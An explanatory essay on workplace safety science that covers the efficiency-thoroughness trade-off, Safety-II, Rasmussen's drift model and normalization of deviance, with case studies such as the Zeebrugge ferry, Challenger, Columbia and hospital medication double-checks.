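# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and the Safety-II defense of variable performance

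## Rules, margins and everyday adjustments at work

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is the choice of how to divide time and effort between preparing or checking an activity and doing it. People make this choice all day at work, mostly without anyone commenting on it. Safety researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about how to judge it, because a shortcut that looks competent on an ordinary day can look negligent after an accident.

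Many hospitals, for example, require two nurses to verify the key details of the patient and the drug before one of them gives certain high-risk medicines. On a busy shift, the second nurse may be at the far end of the ward, and the first may have given this drug every day for months without the check ever turning up a mistake. So the first nurse gives the drug alone. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip the check more often when they know the drug or the patient well, when the risk seems low, or when no colleague is free. Earlier observational studies found compliance rates ranging from about half of doses to nearly all. In a Dutch interview study, *Double checking injectable medication administration*, 27 nurses described assessing staffing, their familiarity with the drug and possible side effects before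 deciding whether to do the physical check.

In *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration*, van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues (2024) note that compliance with double-checking is low, but that most high-risk doses still pass without incident. It is also unclear whether the second nurse prevents many errors. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good studies: one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied.

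The nurse may therefore be right to skip the check, but personal experience cannot establish it. If one dose in a thousand contained an error that a second nurse would catch, a nurse would still have about a 74% chance of seeing 300 clean checks in a row. A check that has never caught an error may be useless or may guard against a rare one, so dropping it could be a sign of skill or the first step toward an accident.

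### Why procedures underdetermine work

Simply following the rule is difficult for the nurse because written instructions never fully settle what a person at work should do. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He observed that work leaves people free to choose among several ways and times to act, all of which reach the goal. Anyone who writes the task down as a fixed sequence has to close off those choices, using criteria that look rational to an instructor. But instructors cannot foresee every local circumstance, and they tend to design a rule for one task in isolation, while the worker has several tasks under way at once. Rasmussen concluded that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in the tightly constrained work of running a nuclear power plant.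 Civil servants have long exploited this by working exactly to rule when they want to strike without walking out.

The problem is acute for aircraft mechanics who service planes between flights. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes how they may have half an hour to turn around an aircraft with many faults, parked far from base, without the right tool or part to hand. Their supervisors take a signature on the job sheet to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, but to the mechanics it means that they finished the job in spite of the shortages. As long as the aircraft fly safely, the supervisors have no reason to doubt their interpretation.

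Sometimes two of an organization's goals conflict. For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed nurses across 91 full or partial shifts in two Australian hospitals. Policy required nurses to wheel a computer with the medication record to the bedside so they could check each drug against the right patient. When a patient carried drug-resistant bacteria, the computer could spread the infection to other patients. One nurse left the computer at the door, explaining that you have to weigh up the risks. Leaving it there made a medication error more likely.

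Longer procedures do not remove the need for judgment. Dekker gives the example of the checklist that pilots run through before landing. Its items are mostly mechanical (landing gear down, flaps set) and a computer could carry them out, yet when Dekker wrote, no commercial aircraft had fully automated the list. Approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so somebody has to decide when to carry out each item. If another rule specified when to do so, somebody would still have to decide when that rule applied.

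Chip and drug manufacturers are partial exceptions. Erik Hollnagel, the safety researcher most closely associated with the defense of everyday adjustments, accepts in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (2017) that they can come close to prescribing work in full, because they keep working conditions within narrow limits and the product repays the considerable cost. He thinks such control is unattainable in most other industries, and perhaps undesirable.

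### Work-as-imagined, work-as-done and the margin

Researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is work as procedures and managers describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. The distinction goes back to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Hollnagel adds that workers also imagine their own work when they arrive in the morning with a plan, but they notice within minutes when the day departs from it and revise it. The people who write procedures for others are separated from the work in place and time, so they correct their procedures late or never.

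Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that the terms "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" allow a comparison without assuming that either side is right. That neutrality is easy to lose because "imagined" sounds like fantasy and "done" like fact. But the imagined version may contain an engineer's knowledge of a hazard that nobody on the shop floor has met.

Performance variability means the differences in how people do the same work from one occasion to the next, including deliberate adjustments. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper on air traffic management that Hollnagel wrote with three colleagues, traces much of this variability to incomplete instructions and to shortages of time or resources. People adjust their work to cope, and the shortages also make their adjustments approximate, though good enough under most conditions. Variability is neither good nor bad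 in itself. It includes a controller changing the order of two landings because of a gust of wind, as well as a controller being tired and slow.

"Workaround" is a narrower term for a way of reaching a goal that bypasses an obstacle, rule or safeguard. Debono and colleagues watched nurses prepare medicines for several patients at once, write bed numbers on alcohol wipes to keep the cups apart, and sign for a drug before giving it. Their definition covers both ways of getting past a barrier and ways of just reaching the goal more easily. In a study of barcode scanning in hospitals, van der Veen and others use the word only for informal, temporary ways of handling exceptions. Skipping the second check because no colleague is available fits both definitions. The harder case is a nurse skipping it every day to save two minutes, which fits only the broader definition.

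The margin is the distance between how people operate a system and the point at which it becomes unsafe. If a warehouse floor collapses under 60 tonnes and carries 40, the margin is 20 tonnes. Few workplaces can measure it this precisely. On a hospital ward, the margin consists of everything that can keep a wrong dose from harming a patient, including the pharmacist, the label, the nurse's attention and the patient's tolerance of the drug. Nobody sees it shrink, because if no error occurs, a day with one defense in place looks the same as a day with three. Rasmussen drew a diagram of how pressure for efficiency and least effort can push work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. It shows an "error margin" between the boundary people perceive and the real one.

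How far a worker departs from a rule is not a measure of how close the work is to causing harm, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Dekker points out that organizations often write rules for the worst case, so on most days a worker can depart from them and still have a wide safety margin. People can also follow the rules and have no margin. Dekker cites the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The copilot suggested a rapid descent and an early fuel dump, but the captain insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists first. The fire made the aircraft uncontrollable, and all 229 people aboard died. The crew could not know how much time they had or whether a faster descent would have worked. Dekker calls their position a double bind, in which people may be blamed whether they fail to adapt when the situation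 demands it or adapt and have the adaptation fail.

### Human error and the compliance cure

The older view of accidents leaves little room for everyday adjustments. It holds that a procedure is the best-considered and therefore safest way to do a job, that applying it is mostly a matter of recognizing the situation and doing what the rule prescribes, and that accidents happen when people fail to do so. On this view, organizations should teach procedures better, enforce them more strictly and add new ones after each accident. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys describe this as a top-down approach in which rules are fixed limits on the worker's freedom and violations are bad behavior to suppress. They contrast it with a bottom-up approach in which experts construct rules locally as they work.

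The older view has support. Commercial aviation standardized its procedures heavily and became very safe, and Dekker, a critic of the compliance model, accepts that procedures can be important in shaping safe practice. He also cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents.

Accident reviewers commonly conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases, and Rasmussen (1999) connects that conclusion with great efforts in training, safety campaigns and research on classifying errors. This often-quoted statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers work back from the accident through the people involved and compare what each of them did with what the procedure required. If people practically never follow procedures to the letter, a reviewer will nearly always find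 someone who did not. That person may have been following the whole workplace's established practice, which had not led to an accident on other days.

The percentage of accidents that involve a departure from procedure does not show whether departures are dangerous, irrelevant or protective unless it is compared with the percentage for ordinary work. Suppose reviewers find a departure in 75% of accidents. If workers also depart from procedure in 75% of jobs that end well, the accident rate is the same with or without a departure. If they do so in only 25% of those jobs, the accident rate is about nine times as high for jobs with a departure as for jobs without one. If they do so in 90%, the rate for jobs with a departure is about a third of the rate for the rest.

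Dekker goes further and overstates the problem by calling such findings tautologies, on the grounds that researchers select only cases that ended in accidents. The findings are uninformative on their own, but an investigator who also counted departures from procedure in uneventful work could turn them into evidence, which might favor the compliance view. Rasmussen's objection also does not cover every case called human error. It applies when the procedure is the only standard for judging the action. A pilot who means to raise the flaps but raises the landing gear instead has made a mistake by their own standard, whatever the manual requires.

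### Two positions on the same adjustment

Hollnagel and other researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working under changing and unexpected conditions, reject the older view outright. They hold that adjustments like the nurse's are normal and are the main reason work succeeds. In their view, good and bad outcomes come from the same everyday variability, so an organization that tries to eliminate it will lose the successes along with the failures. Hollnagel gave the name Safety-II to the position that managers should study how work usually goes well and help people adjust skillfully. However, Hollnagel (2017) also wants managers to keep the variability of work-as-done within acceptable limits.

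Critics respond that adjustments that are harmless individually can together use up the safety margin. A nurse who skips the second check of a drug relies on the pharmacist, who may also have dropped a check, believing that two nurses would look at the drug later. Neither can see what the other has done. Rasmussen made the same point about organizations, where people in one department cannot judge the state of defenses that depend on decisions in another. On this account, a long run of good outcomes is poor evidence of safety, because outcomes stay good until the margin is gone.

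Both sides can accept that procedures are incomplete and that competent people depart from them. They disagree about whether routine success shows that people are managing the risk or only that the safety margin has not yet run out. If people are managing the risk, managers should learn from that success and protect it. If success shows only that the margin has lasted so far, someone has to measure the margin separately, and the people making the adjustments are often badly placed to do so. The nurses whom Debono and colleagues interviewed held both views, describing workarounds as the mark of an expert and as unsafe rule-breaking.

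The same question applies to AI systems that pursue an objective up to a limit. An optimizer is a procedure or AI system that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective. Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot will always stop before hitting a person if it stays below a certain speed, but their proof assumes a dry floor. If faster deliveries score higher, the optimizer will run the robot at the top permitted speed all day. A human driver would probably have stayed somewhat below the limit much of the time, leaving slack for the occasional wet patch. The robot may therefore have less margin while obeying its rule than the nurse has while breaking one. The safety of the robot's schedule depends on how far the speed limit is below the speed at which the robot can no longer stop in time on the real floor.

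## 1997 to 2006: How everyday adjustments can move work toward an accident

In 1997 Rasmussen proposed an explanation of how a workplace can lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* notes that most engineers think of the systems they build as static. Rasmussen instead described how people keep changing the way they run those systems. Over the next decade other researchers extended the idea to spaceflight, the military and hospitals, and it became one of the starting points of resilience engineering.

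### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen drew all the ways people could do their work as an area with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload is more than the staff will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or the safety boundary. People who cross it may have an accident if they cannot get back.

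Inside this area, managers keep pushing for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers keep looking for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Together these pressures move work toward the safety boundary. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay on Rasmussen's diagram, points out that they also generally keep people from reaching the other two boundaries.

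Work also varies from day to day because a colleague is off sick or a delivery arrives late. Rasmussen compared this local variation to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. On its own, the variation would move work toward the safety boundary about as often as away from it. But it also lets people discover which ways of working save effort or money, and they tend to keep those.

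Suppose a warehouse team usually stacks pallets four high. One day space is short, so somebody stacks them five high. Nothing falls, and the aisle is easier to clear. Five soon becomes the usual height, and the next time space is short, somebody tries six. Normal practice gradually moves toward the point where it becomes unsafe, through changes that each seem acceptable. Rasmussen called this migration, and many researchers now call it drift.

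The model is only a sketch. Its axes have no units, and it does not predict how long migration takes, although other researchers later simulated it. Rasmussen based it partly on court reports about disasters, including the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. He concluded that pressure to cut costs had moved these organizations systematically toward an accident, and that a coincidence of independent failures could not explain the disasters. He may be right, but his evidence has the same weakness as the human error statistics he criticized. Almost every organization is under cost pressure, including many that never have a disaster, so an investigator looking back from a disaster will almost always find it.

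### Why nobody notices a missing defense

People in hazardous industries often cannot tell when they are nearing the safety boundary, which makes them more likely to drift across it. The boundary is hard to see because engineers protect against major accidents with several defenses, a strategy called defense in depth. Rasmussen observed that in such plants, as on the hospital ward, nobody notices the loss of one defense while the others hold.

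Suppose a plant has three independent defenses, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and they are needed 1,000 times a year. With all three in place, the annual chance of an accident is about 0.1%. If the day shift drops one, the chance rises to about 10%, so about nine years out of ten will still pass without an accident. If the night shift then drops another, the plant can expect about ten accidents a year. Each change multiplies the expected number of accidents by 100, but only the night shift's is likely to have consequences that anyone sees.

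One person's safety boundary depends on which defenses other people have already breached, so it can move even when that person does nothing new. Rasmussen expected defenses to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. He argued that a normal variation in somebody's behavior eventually sets off an accident, and that if an extra safety measure had prevented that act, something else would very likely have triggered the accident later.

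### The Zeebrugge ferry

Rasmussen illustrated the argument with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The ferry had sailed with its bow doors open while the crew member responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin. As the ship gathered speed, the sea poured onto the car deck.

Rasmussen looked past the sleeping crew member and drew a tree of the earlier decisions that had helped cause the accident. Some had made the ship less stable: the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company carried too many passengers. Others had changed how the crew docked and departed. Managers had transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and had put the crew under time pressure, and the crew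 had developed unsafe rules of thumb.

The official British inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, described how several of these decisions combined on the day. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the ferry's upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow, and the ship left with its bow still low. The officer supervising the loading was supposed to make sure the doors closed, but company orders also required that officer to be on the bridge for departure. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Standing orders required captains to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

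Each department was trying to do its own job cheaply and on time. A manager selling tickets had no reason to think about the ballast tanks, and the people who planned the routes were not the ones who had to be in two places at departure. After the accident, an investigator could review all the decisions together, but Rasmussen noted that nobody making them was likely to see them all at the time.

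The inquiry partly supports his claim that something else would have triggered the accident. It heard that the company's ferries had put to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions, without disaster. But captains had also asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had turned them down. Making sure that one crew member woke up would have prevented the accident only on that night, whereas a light would have warned the captain about open doors whatever the reason, and so might have done far more than delay the accident. Regulators later made such indicators compulsory.

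### Visible boundaries instead of larger margins

The indicator light is close to what Rasmussen recommended. He considered three ways to keep work on the safe side of the boundary and had doubts about the two most familiar ones.

An organization can widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, but people are likely to adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen cited research on anti-lock brakes, including a German comparison of taxis with and without them, and on new bicycle paths in Copenhagen. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had explained such findings by proposing that people try to keep their perceived risk stable. Rasmussen thought that drivers respond to how the car handles near the point of losing control, rather than to abstract risk. On his account, safety after a redesign depends on how easily people can recover near that point. An intended improvement may make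 accidents more likely if it leaves less room to recover or makes the loss of control more sudden.

This argument is strongest where people notice the extra margin and gain something by using it. Drivers may go faster when they can feel that their brakes have improved, but workers who don't know that a fire wall has been thickened have no reason to work differently.

Another option is a safety campaign, which pushes people away from the boundary and can offset the pressures of cost and effort, but only while it lasts. Rasmussen accepted that industry had reached a high level of safety through such empirical methods, but he expected that further large improvements would require changing what shapes people's behavior in each kind of work.

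His preferred remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to workers, and give workers opportunities to learn to cope near them. He thought this could also make work more efficient. He argued that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that is likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure.

Two hypothetical cranes are identical except that only one has an accurate load gauge. Its operators regularly lift 90% of what the crane can bear. The other crane's operators have a rule to stay below half its capacity, but they have learned that the rule is very cautious, so they exceed it whenever they are in a hurry, guessing the weight by eye. The crane without the gauge has the larger official margin, but its operators are more likely to overload it.

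The remedy requires somebody to know where the boundary is. Rasmussen thought engineers could find it for tightly coupled plants with well-defined hazards, such as nuclear and chemical plants, by analyzing in advance how an accident could develop. Operators then have to maintain the conditions the analysis assumed, so engineers must state those assumptions explicitly. He observed that most recent major accidents in large industrial systems seemed to have happened when organizations under competitive pressure ran the systems outside those conditions. For less structured work, which includes most of what happens on a hospital ward, finding the boundaries was still a research problem.

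The safe limit for one person's work can depend on what other people have done. If the day shift switches off something that changes the night shift's limit, a fixed line on a dial will be wrong for the night shift. Rasmussen therefore asked whether everyone whose decisions affect a hazard has up-to-date information about its state, understands how it responds and is committed to controlling it. He said only that operating near a known boundary *may* be safer than keeping a large margin, and he offered no measurements comparing the two. The claim is plausible for the crane with the gauge, but it would fail if the gauge read 20% too low.

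### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The engineers responsible for the shuttle had physical evidence that something was wrong, and they had examined it repeatedly before the launch.

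The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the history of the joint in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The joint was designed on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981 and after later ones. They investigated and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. They recorded their reasons and approved further flights. They then came to expect the damage they had accepted, and judged the next case against it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning.

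The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to one of the calculations behind this acceptance. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of the way into a ring. NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep. But the designers had not intended the ring to erode at all. Feynman argued that the erosion showed the engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not use the depth of the erosion to calculate how much margin remained.

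In Rasmussen's model, people drift because the loss of a defense has no visible effect. Vaughan describes a case in which NASA and its contractor saw the effects and discussed them in formal reviews. Vaughan found that they had largely followed the organization's rules in doing so, and that schedule pressure had come to seem an ordinary part of the job. Drift therefore does not require anyone to break a rule or hide a problem, and making a boundary visible is not enough to prevent it if the people watching the boundary can agree to move it in a series of reasonable-looking steps.

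The term has since broadened. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, applied it to medical staff who violate recognized standards of practice, and argued that even flagrant violations can become normal and persist for years. The engineers in Vaughan's book were mostly complying with procedure, so an organization that looked for normalized deviance only by counting broken rules would have missed theirs.

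### Snook and practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, studied an accident in which different groups' habits combined dangerously. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributed the accident partly to practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

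The operation's planners had written rules to coordinate all flights in the no-fly zone. But on most days the helicopter and fighter crews had little to do with each other, and each group settled into habits that suited its own work. The helicopter crews routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it for enemy aircraft, although the fighter crews' orders implied that nobody would. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used the wrong identification code. These habits did not matter until the two groups met and each acted as if the other were following the original plan. The crew of a radar plane, whose job included keeping track of both, did not intervene.

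Rasmussen had already said that one department cannot see the state of defenses in another. Snook explained why people go on relying on a rule that others have abandoned. Most groups know about each other only through the written plan, so they keep using it to predict what the others will do, even after they have stopped following parts of it themselves. A local habit can become established without cost pressure, simply because it works and people repeat it.

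It also means that a group cannot detect its own drift from its own results. The helicopter crews' habits might have been safe if the fighter pilots had known about them, and the plan would have been safe if everyone had followed it. Snook's case supports asking workers how they really do the job, but the other groups that depend on those workers also have to learn the answers.

### Amalberti's framework for violations

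In 2006, René Amalberti, a French physician and specialist in aviation safety, worked with Charles Vincent and other colleagues to adapt Rasmussen's model to health care, giving managers a way to decide which departures from procedure to accept. They defined violations as deliberate deviations from standard procedure and argued that managers could manage but not eliminate them.

Amalberti and colleagues' most surprising claim was that violations can be a mark of a very safe system. People can only violate rules that exist, so an organization with many rules and defenses offers many opportunities for violations. A clinic that has never required a second nurse to check a drug will have no violations of that requirement, but its patients are no safer for it. In extremely safe systems, violations may even become more common than errors. They also saw benefits in violations, which often improve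 performance and make staff more satisfied. Most have limited consequences for safety too, so managers tolerate or even encourage them.

The framework has three phases. At first, people work within the limits that the designers and rule makers intended. Under pressure, they begin to make minor departures that save time or get around a shortage. If these bring benefits and no obvious harm, they can become an accepted way of working, which the framework calls Borderline Tolerated Conditions of Use. Work may stay there, return to the original practice or move on to extreme violations that put patients in direct danger.

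Amalberti and colleagues recommended that managers respond differently to each phase, by relaxing constraints that people cannot reasonably work within, relying on staff to keep one another's accepted departures in check, and restraining individuals whose violations have become dangerous. This approach tolerates common, low-consequence departures as long as colleagues can see and discuss them. Its weakness is that it relies on people to judge which departures have low consequences. The drug check, the helicopter's radio frequency and the ferry's unreported doors all looked minor to the people involved, and colleagues who share a habit may be poor judges of it.

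Two anesthetists at the Percy military hospital in France observed declining compliance with one rule between January 2004 and January 2005, without telling their colleagues they were monitoring it. The chief anesthetist had asked doctors to record their plan for each patient the day before surgery, including the drugs and the method for keeping the airway open. Doctors recorded an average of 62% of these items before the rule and 78% in the two weeks after it began. The figure stayed fairly high for six months but had fallen almost to its original level after a year.

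The doctors said more urgent duties had come first, or that the rule seemed irrelevant on Sundays and in emergencies. One doctor refused to come back on a Sunday to see a patient who had arrived late and was not critically ill. The discussion that followed convinced the staff that the rule was not absolutely necessary.

The disasters entered the record because something had gone wrong, but this case did not, so it is better evidence that people let rules lapse under everyday pressure. It is weaker evidence that they were moving toward an accident, because the department had only nine anesthetists and none of the adverse events recorded during the study were related to the rule. The doctors may have been weakening a safeguard or sensibly dropping some paperwork.

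Vincent revised the framework twenty years later. English and Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, note that the original framework drew largely on well-resourced industries and hospitals. It called conditions in which people clearly violate the normal limits of good practice the "Forbidden Space", and it assumed that nobody would accept such conditions as the default. English and Vincent argue that staff in many hospitals in poorer countries work in these conditions all the time. A junior doctor treating a child with life-threatening anemia may have to choose between blood that nobody has screened for viruses and no blood at all. To English and Vincent, calling this forbidden makes little sense because the doctor has no acceptable alternative.

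English and Vincent instead propose speaking of risks that the health system tolerates. They divide working conditions into five zones, with examples from units for sick newborns. Near the safe end, staff reuse single-use equipment after careful cleaning, or check stable babies less often under agreed criteria. Further along, they miss identity checks before treatment. At the far end, babies share incubators and staff review them only after they have deteriorated. English and Vincent remark that this coping can look like everyday resilience from a distance but is better described up close as an everyday crisis. They recommend that researchers find out which zone a hospital is in before introducing a new treatment or technology and, in the worst cases, repair staffing and supplies first.

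Their paper illustrates its argument with examples but does not measure how much harm occurs in each zone. Still, it resolves an ambiguity in the earlier framework. Managers who tolerate a workaround may be respecting the judgment of skilled staff, or they may be avoiding the cost of hiring another nurse.

### Columbia and the founding of resilience engineering

Resilience engineering began with the same worry about drift. Its founders held their first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the resulting book, *Resilience Engineering* (2006). They wanted safety researchers to study how organizations anticipate trouble and adapt to it, as well as how they fail. Hollnagel already held the view of success and failure that he later developed into Safety-II. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, later became one of Safety-II's sharpest critics.

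Woods, who studies how people and machines work together under pressure, had made the case for the new field a year before the symposium, when he testified to a US Senate committee in October 2003 about the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch that January, and *Columbia* broke up as it reentered the atmosphere on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

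The foam had a similar history to the O-rings. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on many flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece broke away from the same part of the fuel tank and struck a booster. Managers asked for an analysis but let the next flights go ahead before it was finished. They were trying to meet a deadline for completing a stage of the International Space Station. After the foam hit *Columbia*, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

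Woods identified several patterns in this history, beginning with a drift toward failure as production pressure eroded defenses. NASA had taken past success as a reason for confidence when it should have been looking for new ways the shuttle could fail. Different groups each had part of the evidence about the foam, communication between them broke down, and nobody revised the overall assessment as evidence accumulated.

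Woods also differed from Rasmussen on what pressure does. *Transgressing the boundaries* explains that Rasmussen thought pressure pushes work toward a single safety boundary. Woods describes several boundaries that people can cross, comparing a system to an aircraft that can fly safely only within certain limits of speed and altitude. Pressure also makes a system brittle, meaning that it performs badly as it nears its limits. Woods's later work concerns how an organization can extend its limits as it approaches them, for example by keeping people and equipment in reserve.

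For NASA, this meant being willing to give up some production when the signs of danger were still ambiguous. Woods called this a sacrifice judgment. It is hard to make because managers can measure the cost of a delayed launch immediately but may never find out whether the delay prevented an accident. He therefore wanted NASA to have a safety organization with its own resources and authority, close enough to daily work to know what was happening but independent enough to challenge managers when the schedule was reducing the safety margin.

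## 2009: The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Managers face Woods's sacrifice judgment only occasionally, when they have to decide whether to delay a launch. In his 2009 book on the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel argued that everyone at work faces a smaller version of this judgment in practically every task, and that people usually give up thoroughness to save time.

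### The principle and its two corollaries

In a 2013 presentation with the same title, Hollnagel states the principle that people and organizations practically always trade off the resources they spend preparing an activity against those they spend doing it. They favor thoroughness when safety or quality matters most, and efficiency when output matters most.

Hounsgaard, a Danish specialist in hospital quality who has worked with Hollnagel since 2011, defines the two terms more fully in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (2018). Being thorough means going ahead only when confident that the conditions for success are in place and that the activity will not cause an unwanted outcome. Being efficient means using just enough resources, including time, money, staff and mental effort, to get an acceptable result.

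Hollnagel concludes that nobody can maximize efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and that no activity can be expected to succeed without a minimum of each. A pilot who responds instantly to a warning light may be solving the wrong problem, but one who studies it for too long may miss the next warning or have no time left to respond.

A person doing a given job with given equipment cannot maximize both efficiency and thoroughness, but better equipment can improve both at once. *Safety and Production* describes embossing presses at a du Pont plant that two workers ran at about five impressions a minute for fifteen years, during which several operators lost most of a hand. The company then developed guards that did not get in the way of positioning the material, and the presses could run at nine impressions a minute. Later, one worker could operate each press. *The speed—accuracy trade-off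 in industry* makes the point more generally: speed and accuracy pull against each other within a task, but changes to the whole system can improve quality and throughput together. A manager who accepts that workers must make a trade-off should still ask whether it has to be so large.

The claim about a minimum is harder to apply, because Hollnagel offers no way to calculate how much thoroughness is enough.

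### Earlier statements

Hollnagel had been developing the idea for several years before the book. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), he criticized human reliability assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely a person is to fail at a task and add the figure to their calculations about pumps and valves. He objected that people do not have a fixed error rate, as a component might. He argued that whether an action fails depends on the conditions, so analysts should study how those conditions vary.

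The trade-off helps explain why conditions matter so much, since people adjust to them. By January 2006 Hollnagel had a web page about it at Linköping University in Sweden. *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006), a post on a knowledge management blog, quoted the page. Hollnagel wrote that people's adaptability is the reason for their efficiency and also for their failures, though "never the cause". He seems to have meant that a shortcut that usually works cannot by itself explain why it failed on a particular day.

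He also presented the principle in a December 2008 lecture, which Namahn's *To err is human* (2008) summarizes. His example was a bird that feeds in the open, where there is more food and more danger. It could eat less and stay safer under cover. He said he was most interested in investigating "non-accidents".

The idea that success and failure share an origin predates Hollnagel's book. *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book by Patient Safety Solutions, reports that Hollnagel acknowledged his principle expressed the same idea as a remark by the psychologist James Reason, who called correct performance and systematic error two sides of the same coin. Hollnagel's contribution was to describe the everyday choice between efficiency and thoroughness that connects them.

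### The rules of thumb

People usually use rules of thumb to make trade-offs, and Hounsgaard lists 17 that Hollnagel identified in everyday work. Some concern the state of the job: "it looks fine", "it is normally OK, there is no need to check", "it is good enough for now". Others concern colleagues, such as "it will be checked later by someone else" and "if you don't say anything, I won't either". Several are about pressure, such as "it must be ready in time".

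To these work-related rules Hollnagel adds individual ones, which come from the way people think. *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (Hollnagel, 2019) draws on a 1960 paper by the psychologist James Miller to describe what people do when they receive more information than they can handle. They may skim everything, or ignore whole categories of message. They may sort what remains into "important" and "unimportant", or put it aside for later, which Hollnagel calls a triumph of hope over experience. If the overload continues, they drop part of the input or get help, and may eventually abandon the task. When they have too little information, they guess from what usually happens or from what the situation resembles.

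Organizations have their own rules, including meeting production targets, cutting unnecessary costs and reducing redundancy. Another is negative reporting, in which staff report only problems and managers assume all is well if they hear nothing. The captains of the Zeebrugge ferries worked under such a rule, assuming their ship was ready unless somebody told them otherwise.

Most of these rules are right most of the time, and work would be much slower without them. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, part of a 2014 EUROCONTROL white paper, gives the example of an air traffic controller listening to a readback. The pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch any mistake. Readbacks are usually correct, so controllers listen while also watching displays and recording flight data. If a controller misses an incorrect readback, an investigator may call it "expectation bias". But a controller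 without expectations could hardly work at an acceptable speed.

The rules differ, however, in how much they have to do with safety. "It looks fine" is based on at least some evidence about the thing being checked. "It must be ready in time" is a reason to stop checking that applies whether or not the thing is about to break. A rule that relies on somebody else's check is only as good as the worker's knowledge of what that person does.

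### How two checks become none

Suppose two inspectors each catch 90% of faults. If both inspect every item and their mistakes are independent, they miss one fault in a hundred. An inspector in a hurry who trusts the other to check may reason that skipping an item raises the chance of missing a fault to one in ten. That is correct if the other does check. But if the other is also in a hurry and reasons the same way, they miss every fault in the items both skip.

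Hounsgaard found a chain of such assumptions in the care of Danish patients with back problems. General practitioners were supposed to read the full report of a patient's CT scan, but one read only the headings to save time for other patients, expecting them to cover every finding that needed action. At the hospital that did the scans, staff put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading, as their procedure required. The physicians at the spine center were supposed to assess the scan before admitting the patient, but they normally looked only at the referral letter and the patient's age, because they had a target of assessing every referral on the day it arrived and the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan.

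The report could therefore contain an unexpected finding that none of the doctors who were supposed to act on it had read. The hospital staff had followed the procedure without taking a shortcut, but the procedure was safe only if the doctors receiving the report read past the heading.

People can be equally wrong about how colleagues in their own workplace do the job. The spine center had two official categories for referrals, "urgent" and "normal", but the six physicians who sorted them had added "urgent +", "urgent ++" and "urgent +++", and sometimes went to tell the secretary in person that a case really was urgent. They had never discussed this, and each believed that the others kept to the two official categories.

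Sometimes the other person does check, but the check doesn't confirm what the first person assumes it does. Patient Safety Solutions recounts a case from Hollnagel's book in which a sightseeing company flew a vintage aircraft with unreliable fuel gauges, so the crew measured the fuel by dipping the tanks. The main tanks usually held most of the fuel, and the auxiliary tanks held a 45-minute reserve. One day this was reversed, and somebody mentioned it at the briefing without emphasizing it. The pilot asked whether a technician had dipped the main tanks, and the technician truthfully said yes. The engines later failed, and the pilots made a successful emergency landing.

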